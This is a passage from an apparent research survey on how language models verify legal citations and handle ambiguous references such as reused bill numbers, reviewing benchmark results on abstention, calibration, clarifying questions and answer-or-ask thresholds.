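Wrong page numbers were hard to detect partly because free databases often leave out page numbers. About 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The planted page numbers also always fell within the right opinion, so looking up the case couldn't expose them.

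GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, although half of the excerpts contained at most two citations. It also wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup in 39.7% of the excerpts. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking a whole document would be much more demanding.

GPT-5 found more than ten human errors in the original briefs, including "587 U.S. 460" for "567 U.S. 460".

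### When a genuine citation is missing

An agent may treat a citation as fabricated if it finds no match in a database. The LePhantomCite test excerpts contain 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup can't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors and Qwen3.6-27B flagged 62.1%, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5 and about 11% for Claude Code.

Many of the missing citations use numbers that Westlaw or Lexis assigned. CourtListener may have the opinion but not that number. The citation lookup then fails, but a search by case name or docket number can still find the opinion.

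How much a failed lookup proves depends on how complete the database is. If *f* is the share of citations that are fabricated and *g* is the share of genuine citations missing from the database, then:

P(fabricated | not found) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *g*)

CourtListener lacked about 10% of the distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. At that rate, and assuming a fabricated citation never matches anything, a citation that isn't found has only a 34% chance of being fabricated if 5% of the document's citations are, and a 71% chance if 20% are. A missing citation is therefore a reason to search elsewhere, but only weak evidence of fabrication unless fabrication is common.

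GPT-5 often searched elsewhere, confirming 40 of the missing citations and leaving 33 undecided. In one excerpt, it couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, in CourtListener, but a web search turned up a federal court document that cited the case by that number, so GPT-5 concluded that the citation was correct. This is reasonable evidence, although whoever wrote the document could have copied a wrong number.

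Claude Code instead tried to find the text of the missing opinion directly. Finding the text can confirm that a case exists without confirming that the citation number belongs to it. In *Bevins*, the lawyer cited *Tinch* with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry*. That citation could pass such a check, because a search for *Tinch* might find the real opinion.

The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because the researchers planted no errors in citations that CourtListener lacked. A program that accepted every citation missing from CourtListener would have scored perfectly on these 132. Claude Code's low rate of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that it can distinguish genuine citations that CourtListener lacks from fabricated ones.

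A failed lookup would be more informative if case databases had better coverage. In Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly all court judgments since 2001, and one Canadian ruling described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII". The United States has no free equivalent. The official system for federal court records charges by the page, and commercial databases can cost up to $100 per search.

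### Where identification ends and reading begins

Once a checker has a document, it must separately determine whether this is the document the writer meant and whether it supports what the writer said. Two studies from 2026 focus on the second question by giving models the text of the cited case instead of having them find it.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, started with real citations from court opinions and briefs. He replaced some of them with citations to other cases and changed only the page number in others. The models received the passage and the text of the cited case, or just the cited page if the citation gave one, and had to decide whether the citation supported the passage. The table gives the range across 14 model configurations:

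| Change to the citation | Errors caught in court opinions | Errors caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited nearby | 74–93% | Not tested |
| A different page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The errors in the second row are the closest to wrong-referent errors, because a case cited nearby often deals with the same area of law. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this row, catching 93% of the errors and wrongly flagging 7.7% of the valid citations. GPT-4o caught almost as many errors but flagged 34.9% of the valid citations.

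Checking a cited case's contents against the passage detects a wrong case only if the contents don't fit. A model doing this check would approve the appeals court's decision in *Reid* instead of the Supreme Court's whenever both decisions support the sentence.

The wrong pages that models missed were often on the same general subject. In one example, a passage quotes a ruling that statements "must be analyzed in context". *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* discusses this on page 364, but Verma changed the citation to page 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and attributed an invented sentence to the page. About two thirds of GPT-5's misses of this kind included a similar false claim that the page explicitly supported the passage.

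Verma then told the models to check quotations and to look for support on the exact page. The models caught more wrong pages but also flagged more valid citations. For GPT-5 on court opinions, the share of wrong pages caught rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and the share of valid citations flagged from 11.6% to 16.9%. Some of the remaining misses may not be mistakes, since legal analysts who checked a sample disagreed with 12–16% of the labels.

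Models can also misjudge what an opinion says when they have its full text. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models complete decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. Each claim was supported by the decision, contradicted by it, or absent from it. The best model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly.

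The seven models accepted 15.4% of the absent claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. The hardest absent claims to detect mentioned a relevant precedent that the decision never cited. The models classified 72% of these correctly on average, but Llama 3.3 70B got only 24% right. Models also had some trouble with claims that attributed the majority's ruling to a dissent or the reverse, classifying 86% correctly. In those cases they had the right document but confused the opinions within it.

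Part of the 15.4% comes from a strict definition of support. One decision refers to a violation of "Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a)" without describing the offence. The claim was that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident that caused an injury, which is what that section covers. Many models marked the claim as supported, which the benchmark counted as an error because the description isn't in the decision.

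These models correctly identified what the section number referred to, using knowledge from training. That is useful to a lawyer who wants to know what the case was about. But relying on that knowledge is risky when a section has changed or a number has several referents, because the model may supply the wrong law and treat the document as confirming it. A checker could reduce this risk by retrieving the cited section as it stood on the relevant date.

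Finding the right document and reading it correctly may not be enough. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that a source must also be valid for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. For example, today's German rule on blood samples would fail this test if applied to the March 2017 traffic stop.

### What a lookup removes, leaves and adds

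| Error | Effect of a lookup | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Mostly removes it | The database must cover the cited reporter, and someone must act on the failed match |
| Case name mismatch | Mostly removes it | The checker must compare the names as well as find the number |
| Consistent citation to the wrong decision | Leaves it | The name and number agree |
| Wrong version of a statute | Leaves it | The section exists in both versions |
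| Wrong page or unsupported claim | Leaves it | Someone must read the cited text |
| Genuine citation treated as fabricated | Adds it | The database doesn't have the case or its commercial number |
| Answer based on the nearest document | Adds it | The search returns a similar text, and the link makes the answer look verified |

Retrieval and automated checking help least with bare bill numbers. A case citation includes a name that a checker can compare with the number, but "H.R. 1055" has nothing to compare. A checker that only tests whether the bill exists will approve the reference even if the model described a bill from the wrong Congress. CourtListener returns every match when a case citation is ambiguous, and a bill checker could do the same, but it would need the Congress or some other clue to determine whether the model had chosen the right bill.

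## Do models notice when they cannot tell which authority is meant?

Language models usually commit to an answer when they should decline or ask which document the user means. In a test on US case law, text-generating models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of questions where the right one was missing. In tests outside law, models often labelled a question ambiguous when told to judge whether it was, but rarely asked for clarification when told to answer it. Some newer models do ask, at least in tests where every request is ambiguous.

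Three situations can prevent a model from identifying an authority, and each calls for a different reply:

| Situation | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matches | "1 U.S. 200" | That no such case turned up, and where the model looked |
| The right document is missing from the candidates | A search for a tax bill numbered H.R. 1 returns only the election and energy bills | That none of these fits, followed by a wider search |
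| Several documents match | "What did H.R. 1 do?" | A list of the bills, or a question about which Congress |

"I don't know" would be an honest reply in the first two situations but a poor one in the third, because the model may know every bill on the list. A model can also fail to recall a real authority that the question clearly identifies, but that is a failure of memory rather than an ambiguity.

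### When the right holding is missing

Demir's multiple-choice test, described earlier, covers the second situation. In 1,670 of its questions, a similarly worded holding from another case replaced the right one, so the correct answer was "none of these".

In one excerpt, a court cites *In re Bernal* while declining to introduce a remedy "that in hindsight appears better" for the appellant. All six text-generating models chose the replacement holding, which is about remedies that a party did not seek in time.

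Four decision models took the same test. A decision model returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
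| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev was the most cautious model, but it also abstained on more than a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. The published figures imply that it still chose a wrong holding almost as often as Gemini overall (about 18% of all questions, compared with about 19%), because it made that mistake more often than Gemini when the right holding was available.

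Users of a decision model can adjust this trade-off by setting how probable "none" must be before the model abstains. The four models assigned a higher "none" probability to a question without a correct holding than to a question with one 73% to 89% of the time. However, no threshold made any of them better than Gemini. When pplx-decider wrongly abstained as often as Gemini did, it recognised that the holding was missing in 57.7% of the questions without one, compared with 62.2% for Gemini.

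These results may not carry over to identifiers. The study used mostly inexpensive models and offered holdings as options. A model can reject a holding because its content doesn't fit the passage, but all nine bills numbered H.R. 1 since 2009 fit the identifier "H.R. 1" equally well, so a model needs some other clue to reject any of them.

In a side experiment that comes closer to testing this, Demir showed the models only the cited case's citation, without the passage, for 406 questions. Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini 34.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. The best models can evidently match many citations to their holdings. But the right holding was always among the options, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models detect when they can't.

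### Stated confidence and second opinions

In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna had to state its confidence along with each answer. It picked a holding in 60% of the questions where no holding was correct, and its average confidence in those picks was 91%. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models.

GPT-6 Luna was overconfident, but its answers tended to be better when its confidence was higher. Counting answers below 90% confidence as abstentions reduced wrong picks to about the same level as a decision model's veto did. Users need questions with known answers to find such a cutoff, because they can't otherwise tell that 90% from this model means "unsure".

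A well-calibrated model may still abstain on questions it could answer. Demir trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one to imitate Jev's probabilities and the other to predict the right answers. Their calibration errors were almost the same (0.025 and 0.023), but the first abstained on 24.6% of the answerable questions and the second on 7.2%.

Requiring two models to agree reduced errors more than either model's own caution did. When a system accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong holdings fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. But a person would have to review 12.7% of questions unnecessarily, up from 3.0%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an extra lookup.

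Agreement between models helps only if they make different mistakes. In the *Bernal* excerpt, any two of the six text-generating models would have agreed on the wrong holding. Two models asked about "H.R. 1" with no further detail might both describe the 2025 law, because both learned from text that discusses that law more than any other H.R. 1.

### Telling a model not to guess

In a follow-up to their LegalCiteBench tests, Chen and colleagues added an instruction to the questions that ask for a court's citations: "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess." The model was to say that it could not verify the citation and explain the legal issue without inventing cases. Three small open models answered 9,798 questions with and without the instruction:

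| Model | Low-scoring answers that named an authority | Answers that declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% → 69.9% | 10.2% → 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 98.3% | 0% → 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 62.7% | 0% → 37.3% |

The instruction made two of the three models decline more often, but none gave more correct citations. With either wording, at most 0.1% of answers were correct, so declining was nearly always the right reply. All three models still named an authority most of the time.

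The models could answer almost none of the questions correctly, so the experiment can't show whether they decline selectively. A model that declined at random would have looked equally good. Testing this would take questions that each model can sometimes answer correctly.

The experiment tests gaps in memory, not ambiguity. A model that remembers all nine bills numbered H.R. 1 could be certain about each, so an instruction not to guess when uncertain might not prompt it to ask which bill the user means.

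### Reasoning training can reduce abstention

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that models that write out intermediate steps notice less often than models that do not when a question lacks something. They collected more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, which they define broadly enough to include caveats and partial answers. One question gives a dog's dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, without stating the dog's weight.

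The benchmark's questions with false premises resemble references that match nothing, and those with unclear intent are closest to references with several matches. None of its categories concerns legal identifiers.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions were better at answering questions but abstained 24% less often, on average, when they should have. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further but did not improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse.

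Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewarded definite answers, which fits the argument about incentives to guess in "Why Language Models Hallucinate". A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many unnecessary abstentions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap. The reasoning models in that study had internal signals that a problem was unsolvable but often failed to indicate this in their answers.

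### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Much of the research on references with several valid matches uses AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset. AmbigQA examined questions that people had typed into Google and found that more than half had several plausible answers.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 of these questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some of the ambiguities resemble those in legal references. In "Who is Ben Stone?", the name could refer to several characters, much as *United States v. Jones* could refer to several cases. The answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version.

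When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, the models gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, on about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Models asked clarifying questions even less often when they were given retrieved text. In a legal research tool, a passage from one H.R. 1 could make it seem clear which bill is meant, when the search has only returned one of several bills with that number.

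The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it may be smaller than it looks. Most models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their apparent awareness may just be a tendency to say "ambiguous" whenever someone raises the possibility. The instructions also told the models to answer, which discourages them from asking. The models tested are old, with GPT-4.1 among the newest.

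*It Depends* (2025) likewise found that several models almost never hedged or asked for clarification when a reference was ambiguous. People also rarely asked about ambiguous wording in the task-based conversations studied in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025). When a model read one of those conversations, it asked what "the previous one" meant and offered both possible readings.

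### Newer models that do ask

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in conversation. Each conversation starts with an ambiguous request, such as a question about a name that several people share. A second language model plays the user, who has one meaning in mind. The tested model may ask up to five questions before it answers.

| Model | Found the intended meaning | Questions asked, on average |
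|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 79.6% | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 79.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 73.2% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 75.4% | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.1% | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, without reasoning | 63.9% | 1.0 |
| K2 Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 |
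| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.0 |

K2-V2 almost never asked a question and found the intended meaning least often. Asking more questions didn't always help, since K2 Think V2 asked about four per conversation and did worse than Gemini, Grok and GPT-4.1, which asked fewer than two. Reasoning helped Qwen and made little difference to Grok and DeepSeek, so the decline with reasoning that Kirichenko and colleagues measured doesn't occur in every model.

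Su and Cardie also tested GPT-4.1, and it rarely asked questions in their study. The different result here probably reflects the setting more than the model. This benchmark allows questions. All of its requests are ambiguous, so it doesn't measure how often a model would ask for clarification when the request was already clear.

Ta and colleagues also kept only requests whose wording reveals the ambiguity and for which no meaning clearly dominates. A bare bill number often meets neither condition. The words "H.R. 1055" don't show that Congress reuses the number, and one H.R. 1 may be discussed much more than the others.

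A clarifying question is also less useful if the user can't answer it. When the simulated user replied vaguely, Qwen with reasoning asked almost twice as many questions, but its success rate fell from 71.1% to 67.1%. Someone who found "H.R. 1" in an undated article may not know which Congress it came from, so listing the bills with a short description of each could help more than asking "Which Congress?"

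### Confidence in an answer and in a referent

A model can be almost certain of an answer and still have no idea which document the user means. Suppose a user asks about "H.R. 1, the tax bill" and is equally likely to mean the 2017 law or the 2025 law. A model that knows both laws well might answer two questions like this:

| Question | If the user means the 2017 law | If the user means the 2025 law | Confidence in the referent | Confidence in the best answer |
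|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which president signed it? | Trump | Trump | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| In what year did the president sign it? | 2017 | 2025 | 50% | About 50% |

The probability that an answer is right depends on both the referent and the model's knowledge of it:

P(answer is right) = Σ P(referent) × P(answer is right | referent)

Suppose a user asks when a law was signed and is equally likely to mean the 2025 law or one signed in a different year. If the model is 98% sure when the 2025 law was signed, its answer "2025" has only a 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0 = 49% chance of being what the user wanted. A model that has assumed the user means the 2025 law may report 98% confidence without mentioning that assumption.

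Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, analyse both cases. They measure uncertainty about the meaning with entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely laws. A common alternative is to ask a model the question under each possible reading and measure how much the answers differ:

Difference due to the reading = H(answer) − average H(answer | reading)

If each reading has one definite answer and no two readings share an answer, as in the question about the year, this difference equals the entropy of the readings. If all the readings produce the same answers, as in the question about the president, the difference is zero, however unclear the question is.

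The shared answer is correct in that example, but the ambiguity can still cause problems when the user asks a follow-up question such as "What did it do to the standard deduction?" Different readings can also produce the same answer because the model lacks information about one of them. A model with information about only the 2025 law might list that law's provisions even when the prompt specifies the 2017 law. Its answers for the two readings would then match, and the question would look unambiguous.

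### Does confidence drop when a reference is ambiguous?

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) rewrote 539 clear questions by replacing specific names with vague expressions, so that nobody could answer the questions without more information. They then tested 16 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on five non-reasoning models.

The models almost never responded with a clarifying question. They chose one reading and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions they got wrong. A system that warned users only about high-uncertainty answers would therefore miss many ambiguous questions.

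Stated confidence was the best of the 16 methods for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5 on a mix of clear and ambiguous questions. But averaged over all five models, it became much worse at identifying answers to reject once the ambiguous questions were included. The researchers didn't test names shared by several things, so the results could be different for reused bill numbers.

Ambiguity can also make a model look less certain. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a question about how many levels Pac-Man has. The valid answers are 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A program that predicts errors from variation among a model's answers estimated a 73.8% chance of an error.

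Whether an ambiguous reference makes a model look confident or ignorant probably depends on whether the model keeps choosing the same reading. If it describes the 2025 law every time someone asks about H.R. 1, its answers will agree and it will look confident. If it sometimes describes the 2017 law instead, its answers will vary and it will look ignorant, even if every description is accurate. A single confidence score can't distinguish the first case from ordinary knowledge or the second from ordinary error.

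### Looking at the readings instead of the answers

A second model can sometimes identify why a first model is uncertain by reading several of its answers to the same question. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), the second model judged whether the question was unclear, the first model lacked knowledge, or both. Clarifying the questions it labelled unclear greatly reduced the first model's uncertainty. The method works only if the first model's answers vary.

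Nahum and colleagues detect ambiguity from a question's possible meanings instead of from a model's answers. Their method has a model list the meanings, merges equivalent ones, and estimates how likely each one is. Given one ambiguous and one clear question, it ranked the ambiguous one as more ambiguous about 63% of the time, averaged over three datasets. The best method based on answers did so 61% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

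Neither result is good enough to rely on, and the two approaches performed almost equally well on AmbigQA. For bill numbers, a legislative database could handle the hardest step, listing the candidates, so the model would only have to estimate how likely each one is.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on which Georgia is meant, whereas Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct answers to "Where is the Colosseum?" Using this standard, they found 206 questions from AmbigQA's data that earlier methods had wrongly flagged as ambiguous.

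This definition suits parallel citations. A model that cites *Reid* as 490 U.S. 730 in one answer and 109 S. Ct. 2166 in the next has identified the same case both times. However, the definition would treat "Which president signed H.R. 1, the tax bill?" as clear, because the answer is the same for both laws, while Nahum and colleagues would call it ambiguous. Their view is safer for legal research, since the user may go on to cite the law or ask about its contents.

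A system that saves only its answer loses track of which other documents the reference could have meant. *Time and Space* (2026), on AI assistants that keep personal records, gives the example of "mom", which can mean the user's mother or mother-in-law. If the assistant picks one immediately, a wrong link looks the same as a right one in its records. The paper proposes storing both candidates until other evidence, such as the user's confirmation, shows which one is meant.

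## What would calibrated handling of an ambiguous reference require?

To handle "H.R. 1" well, a system has to list the bills it could refer to, allow for the right one being missing from the list, estimate how likely each option is, and weigh those probabilities against how bad a mistake would be. For example, if a wrong choice is ten times as bad as asking the user a question, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure which document the user means. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but apparently never all of them together on legal identifiers.

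### Four steps from a reference to a reply

1. List the documents the identifier could refer to, using a legislative database for bill numbers.
2. Add "none of these", in case the right document is missing.
3. Give every option a probability, with a total of 100%.
4. Choose a reply by comparing the probabilities with the cost of a mistake.

Parts of this already exist. CourtListener's lookup service returns every match for an ambiguous case citation, though without probabilities. To detect ambiguity, Su and Cardie prompted a model to list a question's possible interpretations, and a system could run a similar prompt before the model answers. Developers would have to add a "none of these" option and ask the model how likely each interpretation is.

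Fellegi and Sunter's method sends unclear cases to a clerk, but it is often easier for a chatbot to ask the person who wrote the reference.

### Measuring calibration over referents

A model's probabilities for referents are calibrated if, among the candidates it rates at 70%, about 70% are the document the user meant. "None of these" counts as a candidate too.

The expected calibration error described earlier and another common measure, the Brier score, both use the probability *q* that the model gives its top candidate, and a value *a* that is 1 if that candidate is right and 0 if it is wrong:

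Brier score = average of (*q* − *a*)²
Expected calibration error = Σ (share of references in group) × |average *q* in group − share right in group|

The groups in the second formula contain references with similar values of *q*. Lower is better for both measures. In this invented example, three models each choose the right document for 29 of 40 references but state different probabilities:

| Model | Stated probability | Right choices | Calibration error | Brier score |
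|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for 20 references, 50% for the other 20 | 19 of 20, 10 of 20 | 0 | 0.149 |
| B | 72.5% for all 40 | 29 of 40 | 0 | 0.199 |
| C | 95% for all 40 | 29 of 40 | 0.225 | 0.250 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A's probabilities show which choices need checking. The Brier score reflects this difference and the calibration error doesn't, so an evaluation should report both.

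The Brier score can also cover the whole list of candidates. Suppose a model gives the 2017 law 50%, the 2025 law 40% and "none of these" 10%, and the user meant the 2025 law. The squared errors add up to 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.62.

### When to answer and when to ask

Let a question to the user cost one unit, an answer about the wrong document cost *k* units, and an answer about the right one cost nothing. If the top candidate has probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *k*. Answering is cheaper than asking when:

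(1 − *p*) × *k* < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*k*

This matches the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks with a confidence threshold *t*, where a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Compared with a right answer, declining scores one point less and a wrong answer scores 1/(1 − *t*) points less, so *k* = 1/(1 − *t*).

| Cost of a wrong choice (*k*) | Answer only above | Equivalent penalty on a benchmark |
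|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 point |
| 4 | 75% | 3 points |
| 10 | 90% | 9 points |
| 20 | 95% | 19 points |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. Statisticians call the rule Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies the rule to software that queries medical databases and notes that it is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated.

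In the record linkage example, a candidate for H.R. 1 had a 50% probability of being the right match based on the word "tax" alone, and 95% once the date also matched. With *k* = 10, answering at 50% has an expected penalty of 5, so the model should ask or list the options. At 95% the expected penalty is 0.5, so it should answer.

Calibration affects the total penalty. In the invented example with *k* = 10, model A asks for clarification on 20 of the 40 references and gets one of the other 20 wrong, for a penalty of 30. Model B's confidence never reaches 90%, so it asks about all 40, for a penalty of 40. Model C never asks and makes 11 mistakes, for a penalty of 110.

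Nobody seems to have measured *k* for legal work. Demir knew of no estimate for legal research and tried values of 1, 5 and 10 in the test with missing holdings. With *k* at 1, an inexpensive decision model did nearly as well on its own as any combination of models. With *k* at 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

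A rough range for *k* can still settle many cases. In the H.R. 1 example, any value between 2 and 20 leads to the same two decisions. The right value also depends on the task. For a court filing with *k* = 50, the threshold is 98%, so even the 95% candidate needs checking. For the earlier question about which president signed the tax bill, confusing the two laws does almost no harm.

The rule assumes that the user can answer the question. If only a share *r* of users can, and the model otherwise uses its best guess, asking is worthwhile only when *p* is below 1 − 1/(*rk*). If *k* = 10 and half of users can answer, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%.

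### Five ways to reply

Suppose a user asks, "When did H.R. 1, the tax bill, become law?"

| Reply | Sample sentence | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer silently | "It became law on July 4, 2025." | The user has already named the Congress |
| Answer and name the assumption | "Assuming you mean the 2025 bill (119th Congress), it became law on July 4, 2025." | One candidate is much more likely than the rest |
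| List the alternatives | "The 2017 bill became law on December 22, 2017, and the 2025 bill on July 4, 2025." | A few candidates are plausible and the answers are short |
| Ask | "Do you mean the tax bill from 2017 or the one from 2025?" | The answers are long, or a mistake would be costly |
| Decline | "I found no tax bill with that number in the years I searched." | Nothing fits, even after a wider search |

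Listing works well for this question because it immediately gives the user the right date, whichever law they meant, but each answer needs a label. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives an example of a model answering a history question with "Greater Moravia", "The early Polish state" and "The Holy Roman Empire", without indicating which reading of the question each one fits. The answer "December 22, 2017, or July 4, 2025" would have the same problem.

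Whether people list the options or ask a question also depends on how many options there are. In an experiment reported in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When they didn't know what the customer preferred, they listed everything more often if there were four options and asked a question more often if there were eight. Similarly, a model could list the two tax laws if those are the only candidates, but ask for a subject or a rough date if all nine H.R. 1s since 2009 are possible.

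Their second experiment varied how much harm a mistake would do. For example, opening the wrong kitchen cabinet does much less harm than breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated a clarifying question as more likely when a mistake would do more harm, but only by about 4 points out of 100. Having two possible targets instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points, and a third target made no further difference. People therefore respond to both uncertainty and potential harm, but without the sharp threshold that the formula gives.

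### Why it helps to name the assumption

If a model names the bill it has assumed, a reader who meant another one can correct it with a short reply. Suppose a reader catches a share *c* of wrong assumptions, and a caught mistake costs one unit, the same as a question. The average cost of a wrong choice then falls from *k* to:

*c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × *k*

With *k* = 10, this changes how sure the model needs to be before answering is cheaper than asking:

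| Wrong assumptions that readers catch | Average cost of a wrong choice | Answer above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90% |
| 40% | 6.4 | 84% |
| 90% | 1.9 | 47% |

If readers are attentive, a model can answer many ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. Similarly, a behavior specification quoted in *SpecEval* (2025) advises AI assistants that making an assumption the user can correct may work better than asking a trivial question. The specification also calls for more care when a mistake is hard to reverse, as in a financial transaction.

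Readers may catch fewer mistakes than developers hope. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people AI recommendations for everyday decisions, such as renting a flat, and planted a violation of a stated requirement in two-thirds of them. Participants who were asked no clarifying questions described the violation in only 38% of the faulty recommendations. A phrase like "assuming you mean the 2025 bill" should be easier to spot than a violation in a 200-word answer, but it won't help a reader who doesn't know which bill they need.

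Naming the assumption also fails when nobody reads it. A program that links bill numbers in thousands of news articles might keep the link and discard the sentence that explains it. In that case *c* is zero, and there is no user to ask. The program can apply the same rule with a human review in place of the question, and save the other candidates with their probabilities.

### The cost of too many questions

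A model that asks about every possible ambiguity would be tiresome to use. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, measured this with GPT-5.4 and a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. The table shows results for the AmbigQA questions:

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Average length in turns | Conversations with no wrong assumptions or unnecessary questions |
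|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
| Ask when a question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| Detailed advice on when and what to ask | 0.68 | 2.10 | 39.5% |

The plain instruction to ask prevented about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversations. GPT-5.4 often repeated questions, for example by asking the user to confirm something it had already worked out. Most of these questions had only one or two details to settle, so the same problem could arise with bill numbers, where the Congress is often the only missing detail.

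The detailed advice gave the best balance, but Dutta and colleagues wrote it after reviewing 600 conversations from the three benchmarks they tested it on, so it may work less well elsewhere. Their scoring also treats a list of answers as a series of separate guesses, so it can't show whether a short list would have served the user better.

Well-chosen questions don't necessarily annoy people. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation. They were more satisfied with the assistant than the other half were, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

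They were also less likely to reject a recommendation when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. A user who has just told a legal assistant "the 2017 one" might assume that everything it then says about the bill is right, including the version it quotes. But the questions also made the recommendations more personal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a better-fitting answer.

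### Most users mean the current bill

Someone who types "H.R. 1" in late 2026 probably means the 2025 law, but whether the model should ask depends on how probable that is. At *k* = 10, where a wrong answer is 10 times as bad as a question, the model should answer without asking if 95% of users mean that law. If only 80% do, a silent answer has an expected loss of 2, twice that of a question. Stating the assumption in the answer would reduce the loss to 0.38 if readers catch 90% of the mistakes, so it is the best reply when one candidate is popular but uncertain.

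These shares change over time. After a new Congress begins in January 2027, "the current H.R. 1" will no longer mean the 2025 law. A model trained before then will need access to an up-to-date database, or will at least need to assign a higher probability to "none of these".

The share of users who mean the current bill also differs between audiences. Suppose 80% of an assistant's users are news readers, 98% of whom mean the current bill, and 20% are researchers, 58% of whom do. Overall, 90% of users mean the current bill, so a model that always assumes the current bill with 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero. But it answers 42% of the researchers' questions about the wrong bill. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for each group of users, and again after each new Congress begins.

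### Can a prompt set the threshold?

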